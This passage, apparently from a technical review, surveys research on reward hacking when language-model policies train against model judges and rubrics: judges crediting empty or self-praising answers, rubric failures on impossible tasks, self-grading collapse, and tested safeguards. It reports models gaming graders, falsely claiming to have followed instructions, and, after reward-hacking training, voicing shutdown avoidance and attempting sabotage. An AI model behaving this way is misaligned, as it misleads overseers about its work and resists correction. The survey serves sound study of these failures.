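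A second audit, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge of answers to mathematics problems, using a different prompt that also left out the question. The judge accepted one of the same introductory phrases as an answer 86% of the time. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the same judge accepted that phrase on 24% of MATH problems when the prompt included the question and 12% when it did not. The two audits also used different problems, but their rates without the question differ sevenfold, so neither the 66.8% average for the 72-billion-parameter model nor a much lower figure can be taken as the rate in Qwen3's training.

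Qwen3 clearly didn't learn to answer everything with an empty phrase, since users would have noticed at once. The model had already learned to write long solutions before the general-domain stage, so it would rarely have produced an empty answer for the judge to reward. It would be more worrying if this judge also accepted full, fluent answers that differ from the reference in subtler ways, and an audit with empty answers can't measure whether it does.

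Newer Qwen models are better at rejecting empty answers, though not perfect. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with 14 types of worthless answer. It rejected nearly all of them but accepted one, a lone symbol, on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B accepted each type on at most 1.5% of problems.

### Rubrics for tasks that can't be done

A rubric gives the judge more guidance than a yes-or-no question, but a mistake in the rubric becomes a mistake in the reward. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for such mistakes using 169 tasks that have no honest solution. Each task includes a small set of documents and requires a conclusion that they don't support, so the right response is to explain what is missing. A hidden certificate lists the claims that an honest answer may and may not contain.

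For each task, one model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, with no hint that the task is impossible. A second model (Claude Opus 5) reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to get the highest possible score. A third (Claude Haiku 4.5) scores this answer and a prepared honest one. The rubric fails if the second model's answer scores at least as high as the honest one and a verifier (Claude Opus 5) finds that the second model's answer violates the certificate.

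One task requires a single probability, without hedging, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents contain no trials of prevention and no such probability. Claude Sonnet's rubric awarded 15 points for avoiding uncertain language and 20 for answering "0.0%", on the reasoning that the absence of trials meant the probability was zero. The attacking answer gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

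Across the 150 tasks the researchers gave to all eleven rubric writers, the failure rate ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only open-weight model the paper singles out, failed on 17%. On 45 tasks selected for difficulty, it failed on 69%, and a crude rubric that rewards decisive answers failed on 64%. Rubrics that followed the certificates never failed on these tasks, so a sound rubric was possible. DeepSeek's developers train DeepSeek-V4 with rubric-guided data, but they don't say which model, if any, wrote the rubrics. The researchers didn't test any Qwen or Kimi models.

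The ivermectin rubric penalizes hedging where hedging is honest, a fault that Kimi K2's developers admit in their own rules. K2's developers wrote their rule themselves, but in the ivermectin rubric a model turned the user's demand for a definite figure into points. A general-domain policy will receive many such demands, because people often ask for firm answers to questions that have none.

The researchers added an instruction telling the rubric writer to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming, but this helped only partly. The failure rate on the 45 hard tasks fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, though the drop for Opus 5 could be due to chance.

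The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend on the verifier. When Qin and colleagues kept 45 rubrics, attacks and scores fixed and changed only the verifier, the failure rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6-sol. Self-preference does not explain why GPT-5.6-sol gave a higher rate than Claude. GPT-5.5 wrote the attacks, so a verifier biased toward its own model family would have rejected fewer of them.

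The attacker also has the advantage of being able to read the rubric. A policy in training receives only rewards and has to discover by trial which answers the rubric overrates, but it gets many trials, while the attacker wrote one answer per rubric.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Even a judge that picks the better answer can be exploitable if it picks that answer for a bad reason. A team from Alibaba's Qwen group and two universities measured this in Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They took 1,000 pairs of answers for which human experts had explained their preference, and had GPT-5 break each explanation into three to seven separate reasons. Each judge then gave a verdict and its five most important reasons. Another model matched the two lists one to one, and the score is the share of human reasons that the judge also found:

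rationale consistency = average over pairs of (matched reasons / human reasons)

The best of 19 models found only about 40% of the reasons humans gave. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini picked the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters. Both judges preferred the answer that stayed within the limit to one that exceeded it, but o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini gave credit for a heading that labelled the advertisements as under 100 characters and also praised the emoji. A policy trained under o3-mini could therefore get the same credit by writing the heading and ignoring the limit, much as Llama 4 Maverick learned to claim that it had followed every instruction. In ordinary answers, a heading like this usually comes with text that does meet the limit, so a judge that trusts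 it loses little accuracy on a benchmark.

A judge comparing two answers can easily be right by luck, because random guessing is correct half the time. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compared several models on mathematics problems and on pairwise judging. The models almost never reached a correct mathematical answer through invalid reasoning, but they often chose the better of two answers while giving a flawed critique.

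Training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. The Qwen researchers trained one version of Qwen3-30B-A3B to match human preferences, and another to match both the preferences and the reasons for them. The two versions matched the preferences about equally well during training.

| | Before training | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, mixed tasks | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
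| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it to the other | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The judge trained only on verdicts also gave more reasons that concerned only format, length or tone. It had stopped checking details because easier cues earned the same reward. This is the best evidence in these audits on length and tone, and it suggests that such biases can grow while a developer trains the judge, before any policy trains against it.

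The written reasoning of DeepSeek-V4's judge could deteriorate in the same way if the developers reward only correct verdicts. Requiring a judge to justify its score may also make it less difficult to fool than hoped, because the judge can learn to decide first and justify afterwards.

The researchers trained a policy with each of the two judges. Using the judge trained on reasons led to a higher win rate in creative writing on Arena-Hard 2.0, 69.1% against 62.0%, though a language model graded that test too. Rationale consistency gives a judge no credit for a good reason that the human experts didn't mention, so a score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of the judge's reasons were bad.

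### Predicting which errors a policy will find

A list of a judge's errors doesn't show which of them a policy will learn to exploit, because a policy can't earn reward from an answer that it never writes. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine two measurements, both taken before training:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

A pattern's exposure is the number of wrongly rewarded answers to expect from it in each step at the start of training. It is the number of answers per step, multiplied by the share that show the pattern and the rate at which the judge accepts them. In one run, 2.13% of the policy's answers made a bare claim of authority, and the judge accepted 61% of those. Another 0.59% asserted their own correctness with a vague reference to a proof, and the judge accepted 90% of those. With 256 answers per step, the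 exposures were 3.3 and 1.4. The policy exploited the claim of authority first, as predicted, although an audit of the judge alone would have pointed to the other pattern because the judge accepted it more often.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems with a model judge as its only source of reward, while a hidden program checked the answers. Without intervention, the researchers found only 19 cases of the 14 types of worthless answer under study in 174,760 answers, so they first fine-tuned the policy on examples that contained these patterns at controlled rates.

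In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that pattern in 6 of the 12, and the policy's own habits alone in 2. Exposure also identified the first exploited pattern in all 6 later runs with only two planted patterns, and in 3 of 4 runs in which the researchers blocked one pattern by rule.

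Fixed audits did fairly well in these results. Exposure separated the patterns that the policy exploited from those it didn't with a score of 0.974, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, and the acceptance rate alone scored 0.937. Accuracy on ordinary answers, the usual measure of quality, did not predict exploitation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, was 93.3% accurate as a judge, and a version fine-tuned for checking answers was 97.9% accurate. Yet on hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone symbol on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original.

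The same error can also do no harm on one set of prompts and severe harm on another. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where the judges initially accepted about a fifth of the answers. An accepted exploit therefore scored well above its group's average and received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, the judges initially accepted about two thirds of the answers, and the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8.

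Nobody has made such a prediction for the general-domain stage of a large model. By the same logic, the judge's dangerous errors there would probably involve common habits, such as a confident tone or a closing summary, rather than empty answers. If a policy already writes confidently in half of its answers, the judge has thousands of chances to reward confidence in the first few training steps, so even a slight bias could matter. A developer could check this with a small sample, as Lyu and colleagues estimated the policy's habits from 4,000 answers, about 5% of what one of their training runs produced.

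Such a check still covers only the patterns on the tester's list. Zhao and colleagues tried to extend their list by searching 1.5 million sentences for ones similar to the phrases already on it. They found new phrases that fooled GPT-4o, but all of them resembled the old ones. In training, every answer a policy writes is another test of the judge, and the policy can find errors unlike any the tester has seen. An audit can therefore prove that a judge has a flaw, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that it has none.

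The policy's behavior also changes during training, so a measurement taken at the start goes out of date. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second pattern became established after the first, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first.

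## Experiments that train models against a judge and check with a better one

Training a policy against a judge can expose errors in the judge that no audit has listed. To detect them, researchers use a better judge, called the gold judge, to check the policy's progress. They save a copy of the policy, called a checkpoint, every 25 or 50 training steps and have each checkpoint answer the same held-out prompts. Both judges then score the answers, usually against the same rubric. Some researchers also test the checkpoints on other tasks to see whether the training helped or hurt performance on them.

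Since the prompts, answers and rubric are identical, any difference between the two scores comes from the judges. A constant difference may only mean that one judge is more lenient, but a growing one is evidence of exploitation. Suppose the training judge's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the gold judge's from 0.4 to 0.5. The gap has grown from 0.1 to 0.3, and the gold judge's score has risen only a third as much as the training judge's.

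This design can't detect errors that both judges make. If both overrate confident answers, both curves rise as the policy becomes more confident, and the gap between them stays the same. Using several gold judges from different companies makes shared errors less likely, but the judges may still have some preferences in common.

### A weak judge and a strong one on the same tasks

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each domain, they did one run with OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B, a much better judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different company, served as gold judges.

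Before training, the researchers compared candidate judges with the majority verdict of the gold judges. GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited a criterion in about 5% of its verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 10% of verdicts in medicine and 20% in science. The worst candidate was Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they didn't use for training. It wrongly credited a criterion in 37% of its medical verdicts and wrongly refused one in only 1%. If that model judged its own answers the same way, its policy would have many errors to exploit from the start.

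Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at new credits, meaning the criteria that the training judge accepted at one checkpoint but had not accepted at the one before. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that all three gold judges reject / weight of all new credits

| Training judge | Domain | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
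| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the score it gave climbed steeply, while the gold judges' score rose much less and then levelled off. A rise in the training judge's false new credits is better evidence of exploitation than their level, because answers vary between checkpoints and a judge's random errors will produce some false new credits even if the policy has learned nothing.

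Results were similar on HealthBench, an outside test, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

The stronger judge therefore removed most of the exploitation that this method can detect. How much remained is less clear, because the gold judges were not clearly better than GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers compared all the judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain. The gold judges scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. Some of the credits that the gold judges rejected in GPT-OSS-120B's runs may therefore have been correct.

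GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5 on the same comparison, which used a fixed set of answers. These scores were only four to six points lower than GPT-OSS-120B's, but training against GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false new credits.

A judge's accuracy on fixed answers can be a misleading guide to which judge will train the best policy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed set. By step 800, it gave nearly identical rewards to all the answers within each group that the researchers examined, which left GRPO with almost no training signal from those groups. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge still distinguished between the answers, and training with it produced the best policy according to GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The researchers examined the rewards for only eight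 groups of four answers per judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by the type of mistake the judge made. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. These proportions hardly differed between the two judges or over the course of training. A policy can exploit these errors by mentioning more topics in less detail, which a developer reading the answers is much less likely to notice than self-praise.

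### A rubric that leaves out what matters

A judge following a rubric can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't mention. To separate this problem from judging errors, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three gold judges compare the medical policy trained under GPT-OSS-120B with the untrained model, but without the rubric. The judges had preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

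On scales from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers grew to 2.8 times their original length. The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% depended on whether a claim was true or the answer avoided something undesirable. During training, the policy went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criterion to 42.5%, while its result on the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

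Listing what an answer about chest pain should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. A policy can therefore earn credit by adding material that looks relevant, with little risk of losing any if some of it is wrong.

The stronger judge reduced this damage too. When the gold judges rated overall quality without the rubric, scores in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. The stronger judge therefore closed most of the gap caused by judging errors and roughly half or more of the gap caused by the rubrics, but the untrained model still won in every run.

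Even in the comparison without a rubric, the researchers told the gold judges to count false claims and to rank a short, accurate answer above a long list with several errors. A user who wants thorough answers might prefer the trained policy more often than these judges did. HealthBench favors thoroughness, since its rubrics give 76% of their weight to things an answer should contain, so the policy's HealthBench score could rise even if its answers got worse overall. The link between the rubrics and the decline is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't retrain the policy with more balanced rubrics.

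The researchers found a warning sign that needs no gold judge. At each checkpoint, they had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks for without being prompted. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the gold judges' score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising almost to the end, so a developer could not have used it to decide when to stop. The measure presumably wouldn't reveal a bad rubric, since it tracks progress towards whatever the rubric contains.

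### Which planted biases a policy learns first

Wang and colleagues didn't need a better judge, because they planted the error themselves. A Qwen3.5-27B judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second copy checked for one particular feature. The reward was

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

The researchers could then track the rubric score with and without the bonus. The score without it still reflects the judge's natural biases, so it is only a stand-in for true quality.

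The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on either instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) or the medical conversations of HealthBench. Each run had one of four planted preferences: certain words, a warm closing tone, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout. The researchers defined the start of exploitation as the step when the bonus had become a substantial part of the average reward and the preferred feature was common among the top-scoring answers.

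| Task | Planted preference | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | Warm tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical conversations | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instruction following | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Fixed layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medical conversations | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instruction following | Warm tone | None | – |
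| Medical conversations | Fixed layout | None | – |

The odds ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, calculated over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A ratio of 0.53 means that self-praise was less common in good answers than in poor ones.

Within each task, the policy learned the features in order of their odds ratios. When good answers tend to contain a feature, training for quality also makes the feature more common, so the policy earns the bonus more often, whereas training for quality works against the bonus when the feature tends to appear in poor answers. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure doesn't include this association between a feature and quality. Six onsets are a small sample, but the pattern is worrying for general-domain training. Thoroughness, structure and a confident tone often accompany good answers,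 so a policy should learn early to exploit a judge that overrates them.

Once a policy had found a feature, the feature usually spread quickly. In five of the six runs, its frequency rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed layout, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with 95% or more for the other features. Changing the size of the bonus hardly affected how quickly the layout spread, which suggests that the policy's ability to produce the layout limited its spread.

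Self-praise came last in both tasks, although the developers of Rubicon-preview and the team that trained Llama 4 Maverick encountered it in early experiments. One possible reason is that the planted bonus had a fixed size, whereas Maverick's reward was all or nothing.

Exploitation also left the policy less capable than it would otherwise have been. Training with the unaltered judge raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. When the judge had a planted bias, the score after training was 44.4 if the bias favored certain words, 43.2 if it favored a warm tone, and 36.1, well below the starting score, if it favored self-praise.

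Arena-Hard scores didn't reliably show this kind of damage. The policy that learned self-praise on instruction-following tasks fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on IFBench, a test of explicit instructions, but its Arena-Hard score went from 10.3 to 10.5. Training without a planted bias gave an Arena-Hard score of 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the language model grading Arena-Hard rewards some of the habits the policy had picked up. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot reports all cite Arena-Hard scores as evidence of better open-ended answers.

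Because the researchers knew when exploitation began, they could also test whether other models could find the onset in the training logs. Their detector, an agent built on Qwen3.5-plus, had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compared early and late answers, formed a hypothesis about what had changed, and narrowed down the step at which the change began. It detected exploitation in all six runs, and its onset estimates were off by a total of 120 steps. The run with the fixed layout, where the change was gradual, accounted for 82 of those steps. General coding agents with the same logs also detected exploitation in every run, but their total errors ranged from 198 to 420 steps. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 points missed the exploitation in three of the six runs.

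This kind of check costs about five cents a run, which any developer can afford. But the detector read complete logs after training, when the exploitation was fully developed and easy to recognise. All six runs contained exploitation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often the detector raises false alarms.

### A model's own agreement or grades as the reward

Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 judge their own answers, and neither developer has published a comparison with a gold judge during training. The most similar experiments use smaller models and simpler kinds of self-judging.

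In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own most common answers as the standard. The model answered each mathematics problem 32 times, and each answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched the most common result and 0 otherwise. On two of three training sets, peak performance was about as good as with training on the correct answers. On the third and largest set, with 17,398 competition problems, accuracy on other tests rose for roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

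The reward jumped as accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A policy that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it earns the maximum reward. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, the value DeepSeek used for R1, didn't prevent this.

Other researchers have seen the same failure. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that three models, including Qwen3-8B-Base, declined sharply under majority voting. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen2.5-3B policy correctly calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned full reward.

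Shafayat and colleagues kept training stable by using the untrained model's majority answers as fixed labels. Accuracy was about as good as with labels that changed with the policy. Restricting training to the easiest third of the problems also delayed the collapse. These results suggest that a judge that changes with the policy adds risk, particularly on hard prompts.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains that agreement can work even when the majority is often wrong because training combines many prompts into one update. In a batch, a prompt's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's output on that prompt, so a wrong label does little harm by itself. Errors do more harm when they push the policy in the same direction across prompts. With 256 prompts, unrelated errors of equal size add up to about 16 times one error (the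 square root of 256), while identical errors add up to 256 times one error.

They tested this on Qwen3-1.7B-Base by corrupting correct labels and comparing the resulting update with the one from the correct labels. In this comparison, 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative value means the corrupted update points away from the correct one.

| Source of the reward | Share of wrong labels | Agreement with the right direction |
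|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Labels flipped at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Labels flipped by a rule based on length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Labels flipped by a rule based on length | 31% | −0.13 |
| An existing scalar reward model | – | 0.98 |

(The value above 1 is a sampling error.) These measurements support the distinction between noise and bias better than any argument in a developer's report. A judge that is wrong on a fifth of the answers can be almost harmless or ruinous, depending on whether its errors follow a common rule. The existing reward model did fairly well, though its deviation was small but measurable. That result comes from mathematics, where the researchers had correct answers for comparison, and was measured on the untrained policy, before training could enlarge any bias.

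Self-judging makes a policy worse on a question it usually gets wrong when that prompt is considered alone, but what the policy learns from other problems can correct some of those answers. In the same work, Wilson and colleagues found that 20 steps of majority-vote training corrected the most common answer on 13 of 66 difficult problems that the policy had not trained on. Training on correct answers still did better, raising the accuracy of the majority answer on one test from 74.7% to 84.5%, compared with 77.2% for self-agreement. Twenty steps is also far too short to reach the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed.

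Unlike mathematics problems, open-ended tasks have no final answer that the policy can vote on, so they need a grade. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025), Llama-3.1-8B wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles, graded them, and received those grades as its reward. The reward climbed to about 0.95, but the summaries scored only about 0.05 on an automatic comparison with reference summaries. When the comparison score was the reward instead, the summaries scored about 0.20 on it. The vaguer task left more room for inflated grades, which exceeded the model's actual results by 0.92 on summaries but by only about 0.20 when it classified film reviews as positive or negative.

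These failures don't transfer directly to Kimi K2. Africa and Ting's training made high grades more probable because the grade was part of the output that earned the reward. K2's critic ranks answers in pairs, so it can't give every answer a high score. K2 also doesn't earn reward for agreement, and a policy that gave the same reply to every prompt would lose to any answer that addressed the question. Moonshot also trains the critic on problems with checkable answers, which neither experiment did.

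The result about shared errors does carry over. A preference for confident answers applies across thousands of prompts, so it won't cancel out in a large batch as wrong majority votes do, and ranking doesn't help with that.

DeepSeek-V4 is harder to assess because its developers don't disclose how they reward its judging. Africa and Ting's result would apply fully only if the policy earned reward for giving itself high grades. That is unlikely, since the developers say they use human annotations.

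Some self-judging experiments turn out well. *Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on open-ended questions with itself as the judge, and the model scored only marginally worse on four benchmarks than when it was trained with much larger judges. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a policy compared pairs of its own attempts at programming tasks, and the researchers checked 200 of its verdicts against Kimi K2.5 every ten steps. F1 agreement stayed at roughly 0.6 to 0.7, with some decline later in training, while the policy kept improving. This resembles K2's pairwise ranking, except that the policy compared only attempts that had already passed all the tests, so a mistaken verdict could reward an inefficient solution but not a broken one.

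### Whether gaming a grader spreads to other misconduct

The experiments described so far found damage to the quality of answers. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) tested whether a model that learns to game graders also misbehaves in other ways. Its dataset has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, including 100 coding tasks, according to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which uses the tasks to measure how often models cheat. Each prompt asks for a piece of writing or code and states the metric for grading it, which always has a loophole, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026). For example, a prompt might ask for an essay and say that the grade depends on the number of keywords.

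Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B on answers that used the loopholes. The models then gamed graders in new settings. GPT-4.1 also produced harmful output unrelated to grading, including fantasies of dictatorship and attempts to avoid being shut down. In their abstract, the researchers claim this unrelated harmful output only for GPT-4.1, so the paper is weak evidence that exploiting a judge would make a Qwen3 model dangerous.

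The training method weakens the parallel further. The models learned by supervised fine-tuning to copy cheating that someone else had written, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning has to find an exploit itself, normally without seeing the rubric. Later evidence suggests that the spread doesn't depend on copying. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found that a model that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on coding tasks also attempted sabotage in other settings. But the researchers had first taught that model about ways to cheat, and it cheated by defeating tests, which is plainly against the task's intent. A policy that gradually becomes wordier or more confident because a judge gives such answers higher scores may never produce anything that resembles cheating. It is an open question whether this less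 obvious kind of exploitation spreads in the same way.

### From small experiments to frontier training

Most of the policies in these experiments have between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have a trillion or more, though K2 uses only a fraction of them for each token.

| Experiment | Policy | Source of the reward | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
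| Mahmoud and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7B to 32B | GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B with rubrics | 400 to 475 steps in medicine |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-27B with a planted bias | More than 478 steps in the longest runs |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Agreement with its own majority answer | Collapse after about 400 to 600 steps |
| Africa and Ting | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B | Its own grade | 500 rounds |

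The runs are not obviously shorter than frontier ones. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy generated about a million answers over five passes through the prompts. DeepSeek-R1 generated an estimated 205,000 in the steps that included preference-based rewards. The medical policy trained under GPT-4o-mini had generated about twice as many when its HealthBench score peaked. By this rough measure, DeepSeek stopped before the point at which the small medical policy began to get worse, but still reported exploitation. Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 can't be compared this way because their developers don't report how long the general-domain stage lasted.

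There is little direct evidence on how model size affects exploitation. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The gold judges rated the larger policies' answers higher, but at all three sizes the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. These runs cover only a fourfold increase in size, so they are weak evidence about what would happen with a further thirtyfold increase.

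Exploitation could be worse at the frontier. Small policies struggle to produce some patterns that more capable ones can, as Qwen3-4B did with the fixed layout, so an exploit that spreads slowly in a small model might spread quickly in a large one. Frontier policies also write answers that are hard for their judges to check. GPT-OSS-120B was far more capable than the 7-billion-parameter policy it judged. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, however, was weaker than Qwen3 at some of the tasks it scored, and K2's critic is by design no stronger than its actor.

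Other differences favour the frontier developers. They mix open-ended prompts with tasks that a program can check, and a policy that produced nonsense or gave every prompt the same answer would lose reward on those tasks. They also start from models that already write well, can afford better judges than GPT-4o-mini, and read the answers and can stop a run. These advantages work best against obvious failures like the collapse under majority voting. They offer much less protection against a rubric that rewards completeness and gives little weight to accuracy, because a larger policy can satisfy it with longer and more fluent answers.

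The experimental method is also harder to use at that scale. Mahmoud and colleagues had three models far stronger than their policy available as judges. The developer of a model near the frontier has few stronger judges, and often none for tasks at the limit of the model's ability. Human experts could judge instead, but they are slow and expensive.

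## Which safeguards have been tested, and how well they worked

Developers of open models describe many safeguards but rarely compare models trained with and without each one. Outside researchers have begun to run such comparisons, mostly in 2026 and mostly on Qwen models with at most 35 billion parameters. So far, the clearest gains have come from methods that change the reward while the policy trains. The evidence is weaker for safeguards meant to make a fixed judge harder to fool.

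### Written reasons and votes

DeepSeek has had its judges write out their reasons and vote. Zhao and colleagues tested these two safeguards together on empty answers and got mixed results. The evidence is better for training a judge on human experts' reasons, as the Qwen researchers did, but that involves more than asking a judge to write out its own reasons.

Votes from a single model repeat that model's consistent preferences. Separately trained reward models should share fewer errors, and several researchers have tried combining them. Such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of a 2024 paper. They also take more compute, because the developer has to train and run every member. DeepSeek-V3's training used votes from copies of the same model, which takes less compute and probably protects less.

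### Reference answers and checks by program

Qwen3's developers gave their judge a reference answer so that it would reject fewer correct answers. An audit in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reference can also mislead a judge. The Huawei researchers work on questions about images and divide each rubric's criteria into two groups. If a criterion has a definite target, such as a time or a position in the picture, a language model extracts the value from the policy's answer and a program compares it with the target. A model judge scores the remaining criteria.

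The extracting model never sees the target, because it might otherwise copy the target instead of reading the policy's answer. Neither model sees the image, because a judge with access to it can solve the problem itself and then credit the policy with something the policy never wrote. Zhao and colleagues suspected large judges of a similar error in mathematics.

To test these precautions, the researchers collected 1,000 deliberately bad answers and measured how often the judge gave undeserved credit. The table shows three of the four kinds of bad answer. (The fourth, irrelevant answers, rarely fooled any version.)

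| Set-up | Accuracy on ordinary answers (%) | False credit, no final answer (%) | False credit, wrong but plausible (%) | False credit, written to fool the judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All precautions | 95.0 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Image visible | 94.9 | 14.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Targets visible | 94.6 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
| No program check | 95.3 | 15.1 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The precautions hardly changed accuracy on ordinary answers, so a developer who measured only that would have seen no reason for them. Showing the model the targets raised false credit by about a quarter to a third. Qwen3's reference-based judge always sees the reference. For questions with one right answer, its developers could have avoided this by extracting the answer first. A request for advice has no definite answer to extract, so the judge has to see the reference to use it.

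Yu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with this reward on three datasets. The model averaged 77.7 to 78.2 across 15 benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 when trained on the final answer alone and 73.5 before training. This comparison shows that adding rubrics to a final-answer check helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the program. For both methods, the researchers reported the checkpoint that scored best on these same benchmarks.

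Another feature, which gives zero reward to any answer that fails an essential criterion, would be useful in open-ended training because it stops the policy from compensating with optional extras. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy that earned much of its reward by adding such extras. But programs could check about 61% of the criteria in the data for Huawei's judge, and that share would be far lower for short stories.

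### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

A fixed rubric pays for the same shortcut at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random share of the criteria from the reward each time, usually 30% or 50%, and keep at least three:

reward = (weight of the kept criteria that the answer meets) / (weight of all the kept criteria)

In a given step, the judge scores all answers to one prompt on the same subset of the rubric's criteria, because GRPO compares those answers with one another. Suppose two identical answers meet the first two of four criteria and fail the other two. If the judge scored one answer on the first pair and the other on the second pair, they would receive 1 and 0, and training would reinforce only the first.

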